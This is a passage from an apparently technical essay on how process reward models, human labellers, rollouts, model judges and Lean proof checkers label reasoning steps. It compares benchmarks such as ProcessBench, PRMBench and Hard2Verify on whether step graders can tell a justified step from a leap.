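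A grader that called a step unjustified whenever the prover failed to prove it would reject about one correct textbook step in eight with the best models here, and more than half with the specialised provers. ProofGap also contains no invalid steps, as Xie and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure whether a model would notice one. A successful proof shows that a step follows from the listed assumptions, but a failed attempt could mean that the step is false, that it is a leap, or that the prover is weak.

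### Whether step size is only convention

Given the disagreements among mathematicians, a sceptic might conclude that there is no fact about whether a step is too large, only the conventions of a particular field, and that a grader who marks line 2 down is enforcing etiquette. *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof* (Tanswell, 2024) defends the milder position that several models of informal proof are each good at explaining different features of rigour. If that is right, searching for the one correct step size is probably misguided.

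The natural reply is that one can measure a gap by the work needed to fill it. Convention may determine how much work a writer can leave to the reader, but not how much there is, so line 2 needs more work than line 3 under any convention.

ProofGap offers some support for this. The three specialised provers have different success rates, but the book's seven topics fall in the same order of difficulty for all three, from functions and limits (39% to 44% proved) down to integrals that depend on a parameter (18% to 20%). Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the steps rather than from any one model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the provers are of similar size and all use Lean. The same topics may be hard for all three because Lean's library covers them poorly.

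Tools seem to make a big difference. Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6-sol the tasks in a simpler proof language they had designed, which has 18 commands and a library of 514 theorems. With the help of an automatic solver, the model closed 29.6% of all the tasks, compared with 87.9% of the sample in Lean. The tasks and procedures differed, so this comparison is only rough. But it fits the example of line 2, which takes two sentences to justify if you may use Bertrand's postulate, and pages if you have to prove the postulate first.

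Counting formal steps would not give a neutral measure of a step's size either. Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, argues that informal arguments depend on their content as well as their logical form. If so, a step that is short and obvious to someone who understands the subject may take many steps in a formal language, and counting them would overstate its size.

"Work" can also mean either carrying out a long routine calculation or finding an idea. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by writing it as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Checking this by hand takes a long time, but anyone who can multiply knows what to do. Filling the gap in line 2 without Bertrand's postulate requires an idea. Bourbaki's version of the standard view allows steps that would take only patience to translate. A grader should do the same, and give more weight to how hard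 the missing steps are to find than to how long they are.

So the reply succeeds only with a qualification. A gap has a size only relative to the permitted results, whoever or whatever fills it, and a limit on effort. People choose these, partly by convention, and can choose badly. Once they are fixed, the verdict is no longer a matter of taste. For example, if Bertrand's postulate is permitted and the limit is ten minutes, two graders who disagree about line 2 can settle the disagreement by asking a good undergraduate who knows the theorem to fill the gap.

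## Labelling steps: people, sampled continuations, model judges and proof checkers

Whether a step is an acceptable size depends on who the reader is, which results may be used and how much effort is allowed. Grading projects often settle these questions only indirectly, through how they produce their labels. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the labels learns to score whatever property they track. Labels come from people, sampled continuations, model judges, and proof checkers and similar programs.

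### People

PRM800K is the best-known set of human step labels. Its labellers read a model's solution one step at a time and rated each step positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues showed the labellers the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one approach.

To earn the top rating under the instructions, a step had to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate at that point, and something a smart person might reasonably try. "Easy to verify" meant that checking it took about 30 seconds. Labellers could use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem if a quick search would find it. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, they had to mark the step bad, because its author had not explained it well enough.

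This is a proper test of step size because it specifies a reader, a set of permitted results and a limit on effort. For example, line 2 of the proof about n! asserts without argument that 2p > n. A labeller who knows Bertrand's postulate would probably pass it, while one who doesn't would need to work it out on paper and would fail it. But the rating doesn't record the reason, so a PRM is trained on the same label for a false step and for one that skips too much of the argument.

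Lightman and colleagues explain the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or that are technically valid but poor suggestions. The label let them put off deciding whether to count such steps as good or bad. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress.

The labellers' instructions fit the appendix better. One example asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solution that starts listing 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 deserves a positive rating, since the list will reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, labellers should switch to neutral, because the solution is stalling. The line 2⁹ = 512 is as well justified as 2³ = 8, so the two ratings differ in how useful the step is. Anyone who wants labels for justification should therefore count neutral steps as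 good. Lightman and colleagues also got their best results at picking solutions that way.

Labellers should judge the final line more strictly than earlier steps. In another example, a solution to x² + x = 0 factors it as x(x + 1) = 0, divides by x on the condition that x is not 0, and answers x = −1. The division is fine, but labellers should mark the answer bad because the solution never deals with the case x = 0.

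The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control questions and unfinished tasks leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. At first, labellers rated several candidates for each next step and could write their own, but they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the later phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, they rated complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. In one sample record, a labeller spent 278 seconds on a solution whose third step wrongly equated 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴. If that time were typical, labelling 75,000 solutions would take about 5,800 hours.

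To get the most from the labelling, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right one. The labels therefore include many convincing mistakes, but probably few unjustified steps in solutions that end correctly.

Labellers also had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. Lightman and colleagues kept testing them during the project and removed those whose quality slipped. The 75% threshold was the minimum for admission, not a measure of errors in the final labels. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, read too much into it when they infer that up to a quarter of those labels may be wrong.

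### Sampled continuations

Rollout labels need no human reader. A program cuts the trace after the step in question, has a model write N continuations from that point to a final answer, and compares each answer with the reference. The score of step t is

q_t = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N,

where r_i is 1 if continuation i reaches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A *soft* label uses q_t itself. A *hard* label turns it into good or bad, often by calling a step good if at least one continuation succeeds.

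Labelling steps by sampling continuations can take a lot of computing. At eight continuations per step, a trace of 191 steps needs 1,528 continuations. This is one reason *StepWiser* teaches its model to divide a trace into fewer, larger pieces.

The score depends on what comes after the step, so it can rank an unjustified step above a justified one. Suppose the question is how much larger 13⁵ + 16⁵ is than 17⁵. The answer is 12. The counts in this table are invented and assume N = 16 and a model that is weak at multiplication.

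| Step | Correct? | Earned by what is on the page? | Continuations that reach 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The difference is 12" (with no working) | Yes | No | 16 of 16 |
| "17² = 289, so 17⁵ = 289 × 289 × 17" | Yes | Yes | 3 of 16 |
| "13⁵ = 371,393" (it is 371,293) | No | No | 5 of 16 |

After the leap, the model only has to repeat the number. After the careful step, it still has a long multiplication to do and usually makes a mistake. After the false line, a few continuations recalculate 13⁵ and recover. No cut-off gives the right labels here. If one success is enough, all three steps are labelled good, and if half must succeed, only the leap is. A model better at multiplication might raise the careful step to 16 of 16 without any change to the step.

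Small samples add noise. If continuations from a correct step reach the right answer 10% of the time, all eight will fail in about 43% of cases (0.9⁸), and the step will then get a hard label of "bad". With sixteen continuations, this still happens in about 19% of cases.

*StepWiser* points out a different weakness in hard labels, which treat a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of its remedies is to call a step good when the ratio q_t / q_{t−1} exceeds a threshold. This rewards progress but also favours leaps. A leap in the score from 3/16 to 16/16 has a ratio of 5.3, while a careful derivation spreads the same gain over many lines, some of which may not raise the score at all.

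People have sometimes checked rollout labels directly. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, used a relative rule of this kind. Reviewers checked 450 labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. People who label from scratch usually disagree more than people who correct existing labels, as these reviewers did.

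### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

The most informative comparison of rollout, model-judge and human labels is *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team. They labelled 860,000 solutions with rollouts, using eight continuations per step, and then had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge the steps of the same solutions. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each of these two sets of labels, on PRM800K, and on Math-Shepherd, an older public set of rollout labels.

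The table gives three results for each PRM. "Best of eight" is the percentage of problems answered correctly when the PRM picks one of eight solutions. "First error" is a score out of 100 for finding the first error in a solution, or recognising that there is none. The last column is the percentage of errors found in solutions that still reached the right answer.

| Labels | Training samples | Best of eight | First error | Errors behind right answers |
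|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

Training on human labels gave the best results at finding errors, with the least data. It did slightly worse than training on the Qwen team's rollouts at picking answers, where no PRM in the table beat a simple majority vote (66.2). When the task is to find errors, a PRM should give a low score to a right answer with bad working, but it loses a point for this when only the answer counts.

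Rollouts and the model judge can be compared more directly, because both labelled the same solutions. PRM800K has different problems, with solutions written by a different model, so those differences could explain part of its lead. The last column is also an average over four problem sets, one of which had only seven suitable cases.

Zhang and colleagues also had people check solutions that reached the right answer, all written by one of their own models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Flawed steps were much more common on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of solutions by several models in which people labelled the first error, has a similar pattern. The figures are the percentages of solutions with right answers that had at least one flawed step.

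| Problems | Zhang and colleagues | *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH (competition) | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 43.4 | 51.8 |

These figures are a reason to doubt rollout labels, because a continuation counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. On olympiad problems, close to half of the successes may contain a mistake.

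Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only when the sampled continuations and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on the rest scored 46.3 at finding first errors, about the same as one trained on all the judge's labels. On a larger set, filtering 3 million samples down to 1.5 million raised the score from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, but only to 49.3 with soft labels. They also tried a stricter cut-off on the unfiltered labels. Requiring all eight continuations to succeed, instead of at least one, lowered the score from 40.2 to 29.5. A strict cut-off marks sound steps as wrong when the rest of the solution is hard to complete, as in the invented example.

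Agreement between two sources of labels helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose a step is true but doesn't follow from the steps before it. If all the sampled continuations from that step succeed and the model judge checks only whether the step is true, both methods will label it good, and a filter that requires agreement will keep it.

### Model judges

A model judge reads the steps and writes a verdict on each, which usually takes one model call per solution instead of eight continuations per step. The prompt determines what the verdict measures. Zhang and colleagues asked their judge to verify or recalculate each paragraph, decide whether it was "logically and mathematically valid", and stop at the first error. A capable judge given "the difference is 12" can calculate the difference itself and pass the step, even though the trace contains no calculation.

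*VersaPRM* (2025) gives its judge criteria close to those in the PRM800K instructions. A good step must be checkable from common knowledge, simple calculations or a quick reference, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify is bad even if it is correct. The judge therefore has to assess the size of a step as well as its correctness. But a model can't easily estimate how much effort a person would need, particularly when the step is obvious to the model.

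Agreement with people is hard to interpret too. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search documents before answering, with step labels from a judge called QwQ-32B. Its researchers labelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge 84% of the time. A separate audit by a stronger model used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

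Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate. Still, raw agreement can be high even when kappa is this low. If two graders each pass 90% of steps at random, they agree 82% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

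Some projects train the judge to reason in writing before giving a verdict. For ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) sampled many written critiques, kept those whose verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels, and trained the judge on them. This required only about 1% of the PRM800K labels. Those labels count hard-to-verify steps as bad, so the training should make the judge at least somewhat more likely to reject leaps.

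*StepWiser* instead trains its judge by reinforcement learning on rollout labels. For each piece of a trace, the judge writes an analysis and a verdict, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. With one small model, 70.2% of the pieces counted as good under the rule that one successful rollout is enough, so a judge could have done well by always approving. *StepWiser* prevents this by training on equal numbers of good and bad pieces.

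However, the training target is still the chance of a right answer, even though the judge's written analysis may read like an assessment of whether the step is justified. If a step skips a needed argument but all the continuations after it succeed, a judge that correctly objects to the gap gets a reward of 0, and a judge that approves the step gets 1.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without step labels and reference answers altogether. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and ask how probable a language model finds each sign. For a first error at step j, the score is

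S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log p_t⁺,

where p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p_t⁺ over all the steps. Suppose a trace has three steps, with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error first appearing at step 3 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The alternatives are an error at step 1 (0.10), an error at step 2 (0.18) and no error (about 0.22), so step 3 is the best guess.

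The method scores several traces together, because a model tends to judge more reliably when given other examples. However, the joint score could become very high when every trace was marked as having its error at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were. The method corrects for this and trains a PRM to find the error positions with the best joint scores. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM that also needed human labels.

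Their PRM beat the same base model judging one trace at a time by up to 15 percentage points at finding first errors. The method evidently elicits better judgments than the base model makes on its own. But it has no outside check on them, so if the model rates a familiar theorem as plausible whether or not the trace has justified its use, the labels will have the same fault.

A judge can also score separate properties separately. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, built a grader for reasoning about proofs in Lean. It scores each proposal from 1 to 5 for logic, for fit with the current state of the proof, and for clarity. To get finer scores, they average the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, so 40% on a 3 and 60% on a 4 gives 3.6. A correct but unexplained step could then score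 high for logic and low for clarity, a difference that a single label couldn't show. The experiment is small, with about 1,800 expert-scored training records, and Ji and colleagues present the grader as a way to rank proposals before a resource-intensive check, not as a replacement for the check.

### Proof checkers

In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does the final check, accepting a proof only if every step follows one of a fixed set of basic rules. People usually write *tactics* instead of spelling out those steps. Tactics are commands that search for a proof or carry out a calculation, and each one must produce a record that the kernel can check. A faulty tactic may fail, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

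The aliens' rule for Fermat's Last Theorem is not among the basic rules, so anyone who used it in Lean would have to supply a proof of the theorem, or the step would fail. But a single arithmetic tactic proves the bare assertion that 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵. The tactic works out both sides and leaves a record of the result for the kernel to check.

Automation can fill in a large step and produce a checkable proof, even though the missing calculation never appears in the model's chain of thought. If a grader translates an informal step into Lean and a strong prover proves it, the label shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. It doesn't show that the model that wrote the step had any reason for it. To detect leaps, the grader has to limit the automation, for example by allowing only short proofs or a few simple tactics. The limit matters a great deal, because the best language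 models proved far more of the steps in ProofGap than Lean's standard automatic tactics did.

Lean also lets users leave a step unproved. They can declare any statement as an axiom, or use a placeholder for a proof they mean to write later. A file containing either can still run, so a labelling program should always request Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem.

Checking a finished proof usually takes little computation. Most of the effort goes into translating the steps into a formal language and finding the proofs. Some parts of a trace, such as "let me try factoring", contain no claim to translate.

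### When the formal statement differs from the step

The kernel checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one in the trace. A mismatch can make a correct step fail. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the translator makes n a natural number instead of an integer, the true claim that n − 1 + 1 = n becomes false when n is 0.

A mismatch in the other direction is more dangerous because a bad step passes. Suppose someone translates "p is the largest prime no greater than n" as "p is a prime no greater than n, and every prime is at most p". The second clause should cover only primes *up to n*. Because there are infinitely many primes, no p satisfies the translation, and the kernel will accept any conclusion from assumptions that can't be satisfied, including both 2p > n and 2p < n.

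A simple precaution is to look for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. In the correct version, n = 10 and p = 7 satisfy them, but in the faulty one no example exists. This check catches assumptions that cannot all hold, but not a statement that is weaker than the original, so models or people still have to compare the statement with the original, as they did for ProofGap.

### Labels from solvers, planners and fixed rules

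Starting from formal problems avoids much of this translation. According to its abstract on OpenTrain, a site that summarises papers, FoVer trains PRMs on formal reasoning tasks whose step labels come from tools such as Z3 and Isabelle. Isabelle is a proof assistant like Lean. Z3 is a solver that can search for counterexamples automatically, so on its own it would accept a step that skips reasoning, as long as the conclusion follows from what came before.

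Other formal labelling methods check more closely how a step reaches its conclusion. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step of a symbolic chain states the facts it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and the label depends on whether the step is valid given the steps before it. Having to name a rule makes it much harder to skip part of the reasoning. VeriCoT (2025) starts from ordinary text instead. It translates each step of a trace into first-order logic and identifies the premises the step needs from the question, earlier steps or common knowledge. A solver checks the logic, and a reader can then see which premises the trace assumes. The translation can go wrong here too.

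Pisano and Navigli take labels from planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or moving packages between cities. A program tries many possible actions in each situation and labels them by fixed rules:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Is impossible in the current situation | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will force the plan to return to an earlier situation | 0.5 |
| Is allowed but belongs to no shortest plan | 0.75 |
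| Belongs to a shortest plan | 1 |

This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, using ordinary processors and no sampling from language models. The labels are exact, but those above 0 measure progress towards the goal, which differs from justification because an allowed action can waste time without being an unjustified inference.

Skipping a step also has different effects in planning and mathematics. The bottom block of a stack can't be lifted until the blocks on top are removed, so a plan that skips their removal contains an impossible action and scores 0. In mathematics, a true conclusion is still true if the argument for it is missing. A PRM trained on plans may therefore learn to detect skipped actions but not skipped arguments.

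Rules can label steps outside mathematics when a field has written down its standards. Verifiable Process Reward Models (2026) applies them to medical evidence, where reviewers judge how likely a trial's design is to have biased its results. Guidelines break this judgement into questions. For example, if the people enrolling patients could foresee who would get the treatment, the trial has a high risk of bias from how it assigned patients. A program can check that a trace's verdict follows from its answers to such questions, but to check the answers it needs reference answers from people who have read the trial report. The labels measure compliance with the guideline, which is a good standard for justification only if the guideline is good.

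### Believing a proof one has not followed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Few people will ever follow most of these proofs, so it matters what everyone else is justified in believing about them.

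A reader is justified in believing one of the theorems without reading its proof if she knows that Lean accepted the proof, that the proof used only the standard axioms, and that specialists have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem. She is reasoning in the same way as someone who trusts a calculator after it has done a thousand sums correctly, which is justified although it isn't deductively valid. Unlike Norman, the clairvoyant with no evidence about his own power, she has good evidence that her method is reliable.

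She may even have more reason to trust the proof than someone who read every line, because a reader's small chances of a mistake add up over many steps. Her confidence depends on the kernel, the axioms and the statement, however long the proof is.

But her justification covers only the theorem. The manuscript's prose may skip an argument that the Lean code supplies, or take a different route, so she can't assume that each written step is justified. For someone grading the prose, a checked theorem is much like a right final answer. She also can't explain why the theorem is true, which is often what mathematicians most want from a proof.

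The other 55% of the manuscripts need support instead from experts who have read them or from the record of the system that wrote them. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. That is only 0.4%, but a day is far too short to find most errors. A reader has some reason to believe an unchecked result from this collection, and much more reason once a specialist has worked through it.

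### Scoring the four versions of one step

Suppose a model is asked whether 13⁵ + 16⁵ equals 17⁵. It could calculate both sides in full, compare their last digits, cite Fermat's Last Theorem, or give the answer without justification. The table applies each label source's rules to these four versions. Its entries are predictions, not measurements, and assume a model judge told only to check validity, as in the Qwen team's prompt.

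The bare assertion is the hard case for human labellers. They can verify it with a calculator in 30 seconds, so they might well label it positive if it appeared in the middle of a longer solution. But here it is also the final answer, and the PRM800K instructions require the final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning before it, so they should label it negative. Rollouts can't distinguish the versions, because any continuation that says "no" is correct.

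| Version | People (PRM800K rules) | Rollouts | Model judge | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | Positive | About 16 of 16 | Valid | Pass |
| Last digits | Positive | About 16 of 16 | Valid | Pass, with a proof of the last-digit rule |
| Citation | Positive, since a quick search finds the theorem | About 16 of 16 | Valid | Pass if the library has a proof covering fifth powers |
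| Bare assertion | Negative as a final answer, perhaps positive elsewhere | About 16 of 16 | Probably valid, after the judge does the sum | Pass with an arithmetic tactic, fail if each line must apply one basic rule |

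## Testing whether a step grader can tell a small inference from a leap

Users of a step grader need to know whether it penalizes leaps or only false statements. Four public benchmarks come close to testing this. Each includes some unsupported steps, but none compares a small valid step with a large valid step to the same conclusion. A grader that only worked out whether each line was true could therefore do fairly well on them.

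### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote for school, competition and olympiad problems. For each solution, the grader must either name the earliest wrong step or report that there isn't one. One problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. To get credit, the grader has to name the step that introduces this rule.

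The scoring rule is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, and b is the percentage of flawless solutions it passes. A grader that passes everything scores 0. One with a = 30 and b = 90 scores 45, although the ordinary average is 60.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the labels, using reference solutions. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors, along with missing "necessary justifications" that affect a solution's validity. So the benchmark probably includes some leaps, but nobody can score them separately because the labels don't record the type of error.

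Three labellers, out of at most five, had to agree on each solution. About 30% of the solutions didn't reach that agreement and were dropped. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also remove the most relevant cases, since experts disagree mainly about steps that rely on something unstated.

In December 2024 the best score was 87.9, by OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the best PRM 56.5. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over an ordinary PRM trained in the same set-up, but the Qwen PRM it used for comparison still did best overall.

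Surprisingly, much newer models don't beat o1-mini. Different prompts may partly explain this, but the labels may also limit how high a model can score. The first three labellers all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest problem set.

LSR-Ben applies the same task and scoring rule outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions by 15 models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three labellers with bachelor's degrees marked each solution, then read one another's objections and could change their minds. They also sorted the errors into false background knowledge, contradictions of the given facts, miscalculations, logical errors and other errors.

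A logical error here is a conclusion that "cannot be logically derived or inferred from the available information". This definition covers invalid steps but not valid leaps, whose conclusions can be derived even though the trace omits the derivation.

Gemini-3.8-flash had the best average, 64.4, followed by GPT-5.5 with 58.9. The best PRM scored 37.4, and seven of the thirteen PRMs scored below 20. Gemini's lowest score was on deduction (50.1), where the problems need no outside knowledge. The deduction traces are the longest, at about 21 steps, so the low score may reflect their length as well as the difficulty of judging deductions.

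### Proofs in which every step needs support

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to grading justification. It collects 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a grader can't just check a short final answer. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, with official solutions for reference and three rounds of review.

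Under their rules, a step that says "X follows from Y" gets no credit if the solution hasn't justified Y well enough or has misapplied it. A leap therefore gets the same error label as a false statement or a correct deduction from an earlier mistake, so a grader's total score can't show which of these it catches.

GPT-5 scored 85.8 when judging every step and 69.7 when looking for the first error. The median scores of the 29 graders were 53.1 and 37.3. Random guessing would score 50 when judging every step. Weak graders mostly failed by accepting almost every step. These results date from October 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

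*ProcessBench*, LSR-Ben and Hard2Verify score first errors the same way. The table compares some graders across them. The first four graders use extended reasoning. A dash means these papers give no score for that grader.

| Grader | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 | 26.8 |
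| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.3 | 2.5 |

A good ProcessBench score evidently doesn't carry over to other subjects or to harder proofs.

A grader's score also depends on how it is run. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6, but taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher at finding the first error when asked to judge every step (62.8) than when asked only for the first error (52.5), though judging every step made some weaker models worse.

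Pandit and colleagues also looked at cases where ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B passed steps that people had rejected. In one, a solution showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere, which is invalid. In another, a solution left out a case and also made a leap, applying a theorem of Weyl's without giving the estimate it needed. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they fit the pattern of graders being too lenient.

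### Missing premises and plain errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead of natural ones. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of fault. The dataset has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Most of the labels rest on GPT-4o's work alone, because five volunteers checked only a tenth of the problems. They approved over 92% of the changes they checked.

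The overall score averages two numbers, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising bad steps. Each combines how many of those steps the grader finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8. Human volunteers scored 83.8, and the fourteen PRMs averaged 57.7. A 2026 PRM, described at the end of this section, scored 68.0.

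Three of the nine categories sound like leaps:

- Missing prerequisites: the solution leaves out a premise or condition that it needs. This is the closest match, but GPT-4o's instructions were to make the reasoning go wrong, so many of these omissions probably lead to false results.
- Circular logic: in one example, x² − x − 1 = 0 and the task is to find x³ − 2x + 1. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes, and declares the assumption confirmed. The value really is 2, so this is a true conclusion with a bad argument. But the category also covers solutions that merely return to an earlier line, which wastes space without leaving anything unsupported.
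- Misplaced confidence: the solution makes a *false* statement in a confident tone. True statements that lack support don't belong here.

The next table gives the percentage of bad steps that each of five graders caught in these categories and among plain false statements. The figures for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 come from a sample of 394 problems across all the categories.

| Grader | Plain false statement | Confident false statement | Missing prerequisite | Circular logic |
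|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 (reasoning) | 55.5 | 55.8 | 28.0 | 44.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.8 | 72.7 | 33.1 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0 | 78.1 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.6 | 64.1 | 24.1 | 22.8 |

All five missed many more of the steps with missing prerequisites. Each passed the same share of good steps in both categories, to within five percentage points, so a looser standard doesn't explain the difference.

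Sun and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, with graders missing a smaller share of logical errors than of miscalculations. On LSR-Ben, the four best language models missed 25.1% of logical errors and 36.3% of miscalculations, and the four best PRMs missed 50.5% and 54.7%. The two kinds of error come mostly from different subjects, the miscalculations from chemistry and physics and the logical errors from logic puzzles. This finding is also compatible with the earlier one, because a grader may be good at rejecting an inference that fails but poor at detecting that an argument is missing.

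One of the worked examples in PRMBench contains a leap to a true conclusion. The task is to multiply 1 + cos(π/8), 1 + cos(3π/8), 1 + cos(5π/8) and 1 + cos(7π/8), which gives 1/8. The altered solution contains an irrelevant formula, a remark that it doesn't help, and then the answer with no derivation. Two PRMs, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B, gave the answer line the lowest score of the solution's sixteen lines. This is encouraging, but the remark just before the answer is a strong hint that something is wrong.

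The same example shows why one should read the labels before trusting the score. The labels count the formula for adding two sines as an error, although it is correct and just doesn't help here. Another category counts redundant steps as errors, including a harmless second check of 1.50/1200. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught only 5.4% of redundant steps, which lowers its overall score but is no reason to doubt its judgment of whether a step is justified.

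### Why picking the best of N answers is a poor test

Many papers test a step grader indirectly, by counting how often the solution it picks out of N has the right final answer. If one solution derives the right answer carefully and another leaps to it, picking either earns the same credit, so the test can't show which one the grader scores higher. The test also provides no information about the grader on problems where all N answers are right or all are wrong, and the results depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions.

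Song and colleagues ran this test on thirteen PRMs with eight solutions per problem. The PRMs' PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 68.2, but their best-of-eight scores ranged only from 82.6 to 84.4. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score but picked right answers slightly more often (83.8) than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (83.3), which had one of the highest PRMBench scores.

Song and colleagues compared the two rankings using Somers' D, the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.28 for all thirteen PRMs on four problem sets, so the tests agreed on roughly 64% of pairs. This suggests that the two tests are weakly related. Song and colleagues emphasise a value of −0.05, but that covers only seven of the PRMs and two of the problem sets.

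Best-of-N selection does punish one kind of mistake. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, consider a grader that passes or fails whole solutions. Suppose a share p of the solutions are right, and the grader passes all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance that its pick is right approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If p is 0.3 and α is 0.2, the limit is about 0.68, and sampling more solutions won't raise it. Unless α is zero, failing good solutions lowers the limit too, although they conclude that it matters much less because it only slows progress towards the limit. By their general formula, a grader with the same α that also failed half the right solutions would have a limit of about 0.52. If "right" refers to the final answer, a leap to the right answer never counts as a mistake in either calculation.

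### A matched-step test

A direct test would compare versions of one step that differ as little as possible. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 11. The answer is 1. Each trace below has one earlier line, which the grader should take as established. All remainders are for division by 11.

| Version | Earlier line | Step to grade |
|---|---|---|
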